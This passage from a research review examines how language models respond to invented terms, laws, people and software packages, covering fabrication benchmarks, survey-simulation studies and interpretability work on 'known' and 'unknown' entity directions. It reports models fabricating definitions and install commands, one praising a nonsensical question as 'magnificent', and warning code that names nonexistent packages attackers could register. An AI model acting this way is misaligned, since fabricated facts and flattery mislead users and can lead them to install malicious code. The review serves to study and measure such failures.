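| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 33 | 21 | 19 | 22 | 34 | 37 | 40 |
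| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

Most models do much better when the question leaves open whether the entity exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an invented term as real 2.8% of the time when asked directly whether it existed, but explained the term 35% of the time when asked what it meant. The model evidently had some basis for doubting many of the terms it defined.

Jung and Gonen attribute this to presupposition, much as Schwarz does for survey respondents. Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because asking when a term originated also presupposes that it exists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated answers to only 2.3% of those questions. Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to fabricate when asked whether a term existed than when asked when it originated.

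An invented term's name usually offers more clues to its meaning than to any dates associated with it. Anyone with some medical vocabulary can put together a definition of the invented disease "urodynamic carotid stenosis" from its parts. Jung and Gonen also found high fabrication rates for questions about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other concepts, and they suggest that these questions allow a wider range of plausible answers than questions about dates and places. Survey respondents did something similar when they inferred from its name what the Monetary Control Act must be about.

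The low rates for dates may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because a model that declines to give a date but treats the term as real still counts as abstaining.

For entities, Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage on direct questions disappears. It accepted 29.3% of the invented entities as real and described 28.6% of them. This may be because a small festival or local election can easily exist with little mention in the training text, so an unfamiliar name is weaker evidence of nonexistence than it would be for a disease.

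All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Jung and Gonen tested the models without web search. They noticed that commercial chatbots that search the web before answering often abstain on the invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. Search helps less with obscure real entities that return a few poor results, and hospitals or security agencies may not allow it.

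### Size, reasoning and specialist training

The number in a model's name usually gives its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of fabricated dates for invented entities fell from 32% for the 1.7B model to 10% for the 14B model, then rose to 33% for the 32B model. Llama 3 70B fabricated more often than the 8B version on almost every kind of question. It defined 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version, and gave a place for 36% of the entities, compared with 4%.

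Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models that abstained more on common real concepts, so the larger model's apparent decline could be partly because it is more willing to answer in general.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply, often fabricated when a question assumed that an invented entity existed. GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 4% of invented terms when asked about them directly, but gave a location for 73% when the question assumed they were real. *AbstentionBench* reports a similar weakness. *PHANTOMBENCH* can't show that reasoning training was the cause, because it doesn't compare either of its reasoning models with a version that differs only in that training.

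GPT-OSS 20B seemed to fabricate less with more reasoning. When it was asked what invented terms meant, its fabrication rate fell from 55% at the low reasoning setting to 41% at medium. The medium figure excludes the fifth of replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, but counting all of those as fabrications would give a rate of about 53%, still slightly below the rate at low. For places, the rate fell from 73% to 44%, but the model finished only a quarter of its replies at medium, so the fall could be due to which questions it finished. At the high setting, it finished hardly any replies except to direct questions about existence.

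Training on specialist text had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral 7B fabricated more often than the general Mistral model it came from, at 76% compared with 67%. The legal model SaulLM 7B fabricated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for general Mistral.

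### Rare real things and false claims in abstentions

Tests with invented concepts are of little practical interest unless models treat those concepts like real ones they barely know. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented concepts with those on rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus. They tested eight models on four kinds of question, with terms and entities measured separately, which gave 64 pairs of rates. The correlation between abstention rates on invented and rare concepts was 0.755, compared with only 0.322 between invented concepts and common ones, which appear at least 500 times.

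This correlation supports using invented names as a stand-in for obscure facts. It also suggests that these models have trouble telling an obscure real disease from an invented one, which would be bad for users. It doesn't prove this, because the correlation would still be perfect if a model abstained 30 percentage points more often on invented names than on rare ones for every kind of question.

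A reply that abstains can also mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about something related. They checked these claims against the web and found false information in 11 of the 23 replies, or 17% of all the abstentions. For instance, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then gave a false account of a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

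Sixty-four replies is a small sample, so the true share could be from about 10% to 30%. But all of these replies count as successes in the table above.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to answer

Signal detection theory, which researchers have already used to score overclaiming in people, can measure selectivity without rewarding a model for refusing everything. It uses the hit rate, H, which is the share of real entities that the model answers about, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of invented entities that it answers about.

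The theory supposes that each name produces some amount of evidence that it is real, and that the model answers when the evidence passes a threshold. Real names produce more evidence on average than invented ones, but the two overlap. If both follow normal curves of equal width, the two rates are enough to calculate how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

- d' = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

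Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 30% becomes −0.524. The quantity d' ("d prime") measures how well the model distinguishes real things from invented ones. It is zero if the model answers questions about invented things as often as questions about real ones. The criterion, c, measures the model's reluctance to answer. It is negative if the model tends to answer and positive if it tends to abstain.

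Suppose model A answers about 90% of real entities and 30% of invented ones. Its d' is 1.282 + 0.524, or 1.81, and its c is −(1.282 − 0.524) / 2, or −0.38. Model B is more cautious:

| | Answers about real entities | Answers about invented entities | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Model B | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

A and B are almost equally good at telling real entities from invented ones, and differ mainly in how willing they are to answer. If A's developers raised its threshold for answering until it fabricated on only 5% of invented entities, it would answer about 56% of the real ones, close to B's 60%. Ranking them by fabrication rate would hide this similarity and make B look six times as good as A. Which is preferable depends on whether a made-up answer or an unnecessary refusal does more harm.

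H counts any answer about a real entity, even a wrong one, so a model that gets the date of a real law wrong still scores a hit. Using famous real entities instead of obscure ones also inflates d', because almost any model will recognise them.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about 5,000 cases sampled from each of the three levels of the American federal courts. The models gave false answers to direct, checkable questions between 58% and 88% of the time. They did best on the simplest question, whether a given case was real.

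All the cases in that task were real, however, and Dahl and colleagues attribute part of the success to the models' tendency to say "yes" to any case. They demonstrated this by also asking about fake cases. H and F are both 100% for a model that affirms every case and both 0% for one that denies every case. Neither model can tell real cases from fake ones, but the first would score 100% on a test of only real cases.

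### Requests for software that does not exist

Programmers often ask a model for code that uses a particular package, which is ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry. If the package doesn't exist and the model writes the code anyway, the result can be worse than an error message, because attackers can register the names that models tend to invent. Anyone who then runs the suggested install command installs the attacker's code.

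For *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 requests that nobody could satisfy. Some name a package, software feature or algorithm that does not exist. Others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. They also wrote 91 solvable controls by making small edits to impossible requests, such as replacing an invented package with a real one. They gave both sets to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

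The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests, refused 31%, and gave a sound answer without refusing for the other 15%, for example by correcting a misspelt name. The rate of ungrounded code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Only one of the 1,547 replies to the controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models with lower rates did not achieve them by refusing everything.

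Dasu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise impossible requests, but the controls suggest that the models may instead have a very low threshold for answering. A model that almost never refuses a solvable request could become much more cautious before it lost many useful answers. Taken literally, the pooled figures give a d' of about 3.1 and a c of about −1.7, which would mean that the models discriminate well but answer far too readily. The d' is probably too high, because it depends on that one refusal and because the real packages in the controls may be well known. Still, the model had recognised a problem in at least the 19% of ungrounded replies where it warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway.

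Size helped with impossible mathematics much more than with invented names:

| Model size | Mathematical and other theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The likely reason is that textbooks explain why an algorithm is impossible, and a larger model learns more of what they contain. Hardly anybody writes down that a package does not exist. GPT-OSS offers the cleanest comparison, since its 20B and 120B versions share a training recipe. They fabricated on 79% and 80% of the requests for plausible software. (Dasu and colleagues ran the models up to 32B in a compressed form and the larger ones in full, which may have exaggerated the benefit of size elsewhere in the table.)

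DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671B parameters, fabricated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. When asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models fabricated on that request. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest fabrication rate on invented packages but still fabricated on half of them. In one reply, it credited Microsoft with a nonexistent package for cleaning up user input, which would give a programmer a reason not to check.

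The models fabricated much less often when a request contained a small sign of error. They fabricated on 94% of requests for invented JavaScript packages with ordinary-looking names, but on only 14% of requests that misspelt a real package. Requests for an example to use in internal documentation led to ungrounded code 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. A documentation request implies that a team has already chosen the package, so presupposition again seems to explain the difference. The evidence on wording is limited because each request appeared with only one wording, although the rate for documentation requests remained higher after adjusting for the type of request.

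Checking names against a registry would catch many of these replies, but it would miss the 18% of fabrications about plausible software in which the model wrote working code with real packages and attached the fictional name to it. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, so the rates may not apply to the best commercial ones.

### Nonsense questions and half-flagged answers

petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* (the username belongs to Peter Gostev, who created the benchmark) includes many of those commercial models, but it covers a wider range of false premises. Its 100 questions use 13 techniques, and a plausible but nonexistent framework is only one of them. Another is to apply a real mechanism where it makes no sense, so a model can fail a question in which every term is genuine. Forty of the questions concern software, and finance, law, medicine and physics have 15 each.

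Three models grade every reply, giving 2 for clear pushback, 1 for a partial challenge, and 0 for accepting the nonsense. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results in early 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed back clearly on 91% of the questions, compared with 78% for Qwen 3.5, 48% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 2% for GPT-4o-mini.

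By 7 May 2026, Gostev's leaderboard had grown to 156 rows. The latest addition, the chat version of GPT-5.5, pushed back clearly on 34 of 100 questions, challenged 39 in part and accepted 27. Newer models do not always score higher. Google's score, for example, fell from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of questions also has a large effect. On the benchmark's first version, which had a different set of 55 questions, the same GPT-5.5 model pushed back clearly on only 8, or 15%.

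All 100 questions are nonsense, with no matched sensible questions like the controls in *Refusing the Impossible*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could therefore score well either because it can tell nonsense from an odd but sensible question or because it rejects questions readily.

The grading is also stricter than the word "detection" on the leaderboard's charts suggests. An unsigned critique, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, examined 8,000 of the replies and the instructions to the judges. One question was about a board resolution's "fiduciary intensity", which is not a legal concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was "not a standard legal term", but then offered a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave the reply 0. It seems to fit the description of a partial challenge on Gostev's page, which is a reply that flags issues but still engages with the premise.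 The judges' detailed instructions are stricter, and call for a 0 when a reply gives the user something to act on without challenging the specific incoherence.

By the critique's count, about 6% of failing replies contain explicit language of this kind, such as "nonsensical" or "not a real concept", which is too few to change the overall result. The critique favors separate scores for noticing the problem and for telling the user, but acknowledges that a user may be no better off if a model notices that a medical concept is made up and then recommends a treatment based on it.

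The critique also disputes Arena's explanation of the reasoning results. Arena found that models from most developers other than Anthropic pushed back less often with longer reasoning, and suggested that training teaches reasoning models to solve whatever problem they are given. The critique instead attributes the drop to longer replies, since reasoning made non-Claude models write more and the judges mark down a reply whose answer outweighs its objection. Its example is unconvincing. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro told the user that the effect in question was zero, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and answered it. The critique treats the longer reply as evidence of deeper understanding, but a user would see only praise for a nonsensical question.

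Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Arena's results and is also one of the judges. This conflict of interest is less serious than it looks, because the critique found that the Claude judge gave Anthropic's models slightly lower marks than the other two judges did. GPT-5.2 gave higher marks than the other judges, especially to OpenAI's models. The judges disagreed on 30% of the replies, so small differences between models mean little.

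Other tests would score the "fiduciary intensity" reply differently. Under Jung and Gonen's categories, a reply counts as abstention if the model expresses clear enough doubt about a term before guessing its meaning from its parts. Dasu and colleagues count a reply as hallucination if the model doubts a package but still writes code that uses it. Fabrication rates from these tests therefore can't be compared with each other.

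Each rule makes some sense for its own subject. A reader can set aside a guess about what a phrase might mean, especially if it comes with a warning. But an install command is useful only if someone runs it, and a warning doesn't make it safe to run when the package may not exist.

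## Whether models give opinions on invented laws and people

In the tests described so far, models had to supply facts, definitions or code. A pollster asks only for a reaction, which a model could give without inventing any facts. Nobody appears to have published a study that asks language models whether they favour a nonexistent law, as Bishop's team asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from polls about real issues.

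The closest thing to a direct test asked a model which terms it recognized. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT the Overclaiming Questionnaire, which includes invented terms such as "choraline" that resemble real words. GPT got a perfect score in the first two sessions, so they dropped the test. This is thin evidence, because GPT's training text may have included the questionnaire, and a model asked whether a word is familiar can answer "no". GPT also scored higher than people on a scale of impression management, the tendency to present oneself well to others. Overclaiming is supposed to measure much the same tendency, but GPT did not overclaim, so explanations that work for people may not apply to GPT.

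Invented people have been studied even less. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) examines how models playing Spanish voters rate political messages. It includes two invented names, with 20 requests per name, in a check of the model's knowledge rather than its opinions. The prompt for the ratings tells the model to accept each message's stated author without question, so an invented politician would probably get ratings like anyone else.

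### How the standard method hides abstention

Much of the research on models' opinions follows *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which asked models multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. The prompt lists the options by letter and ends with "Answer:". The researcher records the model's probability for each letter as the next token, ignores every other token, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%.

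Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it favours ("A") or opposes ("B") the Rural Ladder Safety Act. The model gives a 2% probability to "A", 1% to "B" and nearly all the rest to "I", the start of "I have not heard of it". Once the probabilities for "A" and "B" are rescaled to add up to 100%, the model appears to favour the Act by two to one. This method can count an abstention only if the researcher has listed it as an option.

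The letters that label the answer options also affect the answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey. The models tended to choose "A" whatever it stood for. In one illustration, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past year, and it gives "A" a probability of about 80% whether "A" means "yes" or "no". Averaging the two orders leaves "yes" and "no" almost level, although most people in the census answered "no".

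When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders of the answer options, base models of every size gave nearly equal weight to all the options on every question. The answers of models with further training varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census but was still closer to an even split on 19 of the 25 questions. In opinion surveys, models seemed to "represent" whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers.

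Sturgis and Smith reject the "mental coin-flip" as an account of people, but it fits these base models fairly well, except that choosing "A" every time is not really random. The newest models in the study date from early 2024, and later ones may well be steadier.

### Adding "don't know" to the list

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite similar results from Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested whether nine models react to changes in a question as people do. In one comparison, which resembles the filter experiments, they added "don't know" to poll questions that had a middle option, such as "kept about as is". In human surveys, the middle option loses support when "don't know" is added, because some people pick the middle of a scale when they have no view.

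The base versions of Llama 2 shifted in the same direction as people, but weakly. Use of the middle option fell by 4.3 percentage points in the 7B model, 4.1 in the 13B and 2.4 in the 70B. Among the chat versions, which were trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, only the 70B had a statistically significant fall, of 1.6 points. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, use of the middle option rose by 12 points, which is hard to explain as an admission of ignorance.

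These results can't support the conclusion that RLHF makes models less likely to accept an offer of "don't know". They measure how far use of the middle option fell when "don't know" was offered, not how often a model chose "don't know", and the questions were all about real subjects. Typing errors and scrambled letters, which barely affect people's answers, shifted the 7B chat model's use of the middle option by 8 to 16 points and the 13B base model's by about as much as offering "don't know" did. For Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF, the fall was 1.9 points, which is too close to the base and chat figures to separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF.

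In a study of wording effects, Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until they had 50 usable answers, and had to leave out GPT-4 because it gave too few. In a trial, it produced about 21 usable answers per 50 attempts, compared with 48 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none on nearly a quarter of the questions. It tended to begin with "As a language model" or "This is subjective" instead of answering. Those replies would have been the main result in a study of abstention.

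### Forced choice and open questions

The 2023 blog post *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* measured how much the format of a question affects whether ChatGPT gives an opinion. It tested ChatGPT on 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." When asked for its opinion, the GPT-4 version refused on 52 statements and answered directly on 5, while the GPT-3.5 version refused on 33 and answered directly on 24. When ChatGPT had to pick an answer from a list, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time, up from 8% for GPT-4 and 39% for GPT-3.5.

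The authors guess that OpenAI trained its models to follow format requests closely because other programs often depend on the output. That training would push a model to answer even if it had nothing like embarrassment. However, OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT to refuse opinions on controversial political questions, so GPT-4 was probably being neutral about statements it understood. Requiring a choice might override ignorance as easily as it overrides neutrality, but these results don't show that.

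*MillStone* (2025) asked nine models about controversial issues, using six neutral prompts with 15 trials each, and most of the models rarely refused to take a position. All the models that took the full test chose the "pro" side more often than the "con" side, and Llama 3.1 8B chose "pro" 79% of the time. If such a model approved of an invented law, the approval might reflect only its general tendency to choose "pro".

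*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed a dialogue but then declined a survey about its worldview, objecting to defending positions on contested questions "as though I have grounds to do so confidently". This is closer to admitting ignorance than GPT-4's refusals were, because it concerns the grounds for an opinion and not only the wish to stay out of politics.

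The largest recent set of refusals comes from *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, in which Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on public opinion. The topics were real, such as the 2007 Energy Independence Act and fracking, and the models had to answer with a number on a scale of support. The researchers excluded a model from a study if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. This left only three models in all four studies and excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 from every study.

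Reasoning models accounted for 11 of the exclusions and the others for 7, out of a possible 20 each. With five models in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. The information in the prompt seemed to matter more than which company made the model. The prompts also described their subjects, so a model could form an opinion from the description, which it could hardly do from a bare name such as "Public Affairs Act".

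In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where real political parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In the German tests, the models averaged 97% on a combined score for accuracy, impartiality and calibration when the prompt included a clear passage on the party's position. The score fell to 86% without the passage and to 80% when another passage contradicted it. Peters and colleagues trace the failures partly to what models already associate with each party. A guess based on those associations may be correct for a real party, but for an invented one it would be a pseudo-opinion that the model attributes to the party.

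On this evidence, a chat model of late 2026 would probably rarely say it supports an invented law in open conversation, but would do so more often if the user insisted that it choose from a list. The size of the difference is unknown, as is the share of refusals that would occur because the model did not recognise the law.

### When the model plays a respondent

When a researcher asks a model to predict what people would say, rather than what it thinks, a pseudo-opinion can be the right answer. A third of respondents in Cincinnati took a side on the Public Affairs Act, so a simulated sample of 1,000 of them should include about 330 who do the same. If all 1,000 said they had not heard of it, the forecast would be poor, even though that would be an honest reply from a model speaking for itself.

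The distinction affects how some current models answer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares survey answers under different prompts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5.4's agreement averaged 0.80 under small rewordings. It fell to 0.57 when the prompt did not ask the model to pretend, and to 0.55 when the prompt told it to answer as a language model. GPT-4o, an older model, stayed above 0.8 throughout. A test of pseudo-opinions that leaves the role unclear could therefore mix two different kinds of answer.

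Researchers disagree about whether simulated respondents are a good substitute for real ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces optimism about them to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys by giving a model demographic profiles. James Bisbee and colleagues then found that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinions vary, both overall and within groups.

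"Don't know" is one of the things that can go missing. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe four experiments by the polling firm Verasight. For the first, they turned 1,500 real respondents into short written profiles and had GPT-4o-mini answer for each one. Verasight's prompt told the model to act as a substitute for a human respondent. One question was whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, which the firm chose because the training data should contain little about it. The simulated respondents gave essentially no "don't know" answers and put the wrong side ahead. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.)

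Lack of variety in the models' answers could be the cause. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several nuanced questions. People are less predictable, partly because their answers depend on what comes to mind at the time. Suppose 15% of every type of person would say "don't know" about zoning. A model that gives each simulated person the most likely answer will never produce a "don't know", because it isn't the most likely answer for anyone.

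For the Public Affairs Act, the same habit would have the opposite effect. Two-thirds of people declined to take a side, so "don't know" would be the most likely answer for nearly every profile, and the simulated sample might contain no pseudo-opinions. So a shortage of "don't know" answers on real issues doesn't imply that there will be too many opinions on invented ones.

Asking the model for the probability of each answer avoids this problem. Morris and colleagues did so in their latest experiment, in which GPT-5.4 answered 16 questions for 1,000 simulated people. The average error was 6.6 percentage points. It was 2.1 points for approval of President Trump, but 12.8 for a question about whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela. The American operation there took place after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5.4 had no record of it. A model asked to simulate a poll on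 an invented law would similarly have no record of the law.

A model might still get the result right by using the law's name. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) raises the possibility that models imitate survey answers mainly by relying on how similar the questions are in meaning. Such a model would treat a question about the Monetary Control Act like other questions about inflation, as many respondents apparently did.

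A simulated poll can mislead its reader even when the forecast is accurate. If a client gets a bill's name wrong, a table of percentages for and against would not reveal that there is no such bill. The model could forecast that about a third of people would take a side and add, in its own voice, that it does not recognise the bill. Some models already step out of a role for other reasons. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in all 173 recorded attempts to answer as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

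### The missing experiment

A direct test would ask about invented laws, real but obscure laws, and famous laws. Each law would appear in three formats: a forced choice between "favour" and "oppose", the same choice with "don't know" added, and a filter question followed by the choice. Researchers would run every combination on four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of a single model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. OLMo would suit this test because its developers release both the checkpoints and the training text, which the researchers could search for the invented names.

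With 200 laws of each kind, this comes to 7,200 questions. Reversing the order of the two sides and asking about both passing and repealing each law raises the total to 28,800. The model should reply in its own words so that refusals are visible. A follow-up question about what the law does would identify refusals that only reflect neutrality.

The base model's answers are hard to interpret because it continues an interview transcript with whatever a respondent would plausibly say. If it takes a side on 30% of invented laws, it may be predicting fairly accurately how people would answer. A drop to 5% after supervised fine-tuning could then mean that the model had learned to abstain, or only that it had stopped imitating a respondent. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need to give all four checkpoints the same transcript and also question the later ones directly.

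The explanations proposed for people make different predictions, some of which need an extra change to the prompt:

| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it applies to models |
|---|---|
| Pressure to answer | Far fewer opinions on invented and obscure laws with "don't know" or a filter, and little change for famous laws |
| Random choice | An even split between the sides once the order varies, whatever the law's name |
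| Habitual approval | Support for passing a law and also for repealing it |
| Inference from the name | More opinions on a "Monetary Control Act" than on a "Public Affairs Act", in line with the model's views on the subject |
| Trust in the questioner | Fewer opinions after a warning that some of the laws are invented |
| Self-image | More opinions if the model has just described itself as well informed about politics |

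A rise in the last case would show that the model reproduces a human pattern, not that it has a self-image to protect. Consistent answers should also be interpreted carefully. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists unstable answers over time as a sign of a nonattitude in people, but a model set to give its most likely reply will repeat that reply whether or not it reflects an attitude.

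The numbers below are hypothetical. They are percentages of replies that take a side, for a model speaking for itself, and they illustrate how to read the results:

| Checkpoint | Invented, forced choice | Invented, "don't know" offered | Invented, filter first | Obscure, "don't know" offered | Famous, "don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95 | 60 | 50 | 62 | 70 |
| Supervised | 90 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 90 |
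| Preference-tuned | 97 | 60 | 45 | 72 | 98 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 97 | 60 | 8 | 72 | 98 |

Under forced choice, every checkpoint takes a side at least 90% of the time, so that format would reveal almost nothing about how models treat invented laws and people. When "don't know" is an option, the base model still answers about invented laws nearly as often as about famous ones, while the supervised model answers about 30% of the time for invented laws and 90% for famous ones.

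Preference tuning then makes the model more willing to give opinions on both invented and famous laws, but no worse at telling them apart. The rate doubles on invented laws and rises from 90% to 98% on famous ones, while d', the signal-detection measure of how well a model separates real things from invented ones, is about 1.8 both before and after tuning.

Reinforcement learning changes only the result with the filter, which falls from 45% to 8%. If the filter did not affect opinions on famous laws, this would mean that the final model could say that it did not recognise a law when asked separately, but still gave an opinion when the question assumed the law existed. A better filter would help such a model more than additional facts about legislation.

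With 200 invented laws, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The experiment could easily detect a doubling, but not the base model's two-point difference between invented and obscure laws. It should also ask a sample of people the same questions, because the American figures are decades old and a model playing a respondent should be compared with current human results.

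## How a model registers an unfamiliar name, and why it may answer anyway

A model can explain a term even when it wouldn't classify that term as real. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted very few of Jung and Gonen's invented terms as real when asked directly, but explained about a third of them when asked what they meant. The model may lack a reliable way to detect unfamiliar names, or it may have one that doesn't influence its replies enough. Researchers can't tell which from replies alone, so they have examined what happens inside a model between reading a name and answering.

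Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with something meaningful, such as text in French, and call such a pattern a direction. They can measure how strongly a direction is present, and they can steer the model by adding or removing the direction to see how the reply changes.

### Directions for known and unknown names

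Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions that mark whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They worked mainly with two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had each model complete facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

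They then analysed the activations at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They scored each direction by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. They ranked the directions by their worst score across the four types of entity, so that a direction that worked only for films, for example, would rank low.

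In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Most of the words in the altered names are familiar, so the "unknown" direction must depend on how they combine. It may also respond to invented laws, whose names tend to consist of ordinary words, but the study included no laws.

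Steering a model with these directions can change whether it refuses a question. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some questions about unknown entities without any intervention. With the "unknown" direction added, it refused nearly all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly overall, but in one example the model went from refusing a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, to making up an answer.

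When a model answers a question about a known person, components in its later layers, called attention heads, copy stored facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues also found that these heads give less weight to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the heads give less weight to known names too, so the direction seems to block fact retrieval as well as prompting a refusal.

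In this study, "unknown" means unknown to the model, and most of the unknown entities were real. The direction therefore marks unfamiliarity and can't distinguish an obscure song from an invented one. The interventions were also extreme, since the amount added was about twice the size of the activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### A refusal that is on by default

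In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the same decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found almost the reverse of the arrangement one might expect. They mapped which features (directions of a similar kind) strengthened or weakened others as the model produced a particular reply.

In one of their examples, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

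For the second reply, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, while "can't answer" features pushed it towards an apology. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features, so the model was already set to decline before the name had any effect. Features for unknown names, which any name appears to activate by default, pushed it further towards declining.

On this account, the model declines unless something familiar switches the refusal off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

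To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit also suggests how a model can fabricate an answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known" features, which held back the refusal even though the model had no correct answer to give. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline.

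An invented law might cause the same error if its name resembles a real law's. The researchers did not test this, and "20 Angry Men" shows that a model can also register a near match as unfamiliar.

Their evidence comes from one model and a handful of prompts, and they say their method didn't satisfactorily explain many other cases. Their interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, whereas adding the "unknown" direction to Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost everything. The studies used different models and methods, so these results don't contradict each other, but neither study establishes a mechanism that holds for language models in general.

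### The odds of "real" against "fictional"

Researchers can also measure recognition without opening up the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave models an unfinished answer such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probability of continuing with "real" against the probability of "fictional". The score for one wording is

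score = p(real) / [p(real) + p(fictional)]

where each p is an average probability per token, so that a longer word isn't penalised for its length. If p is 2% for "real" and 18% for "fictional", the score is 2/20, or 10%. Nutter and colleagues averaged the scores over seven wordings and several system prompts (background instructions to the model).

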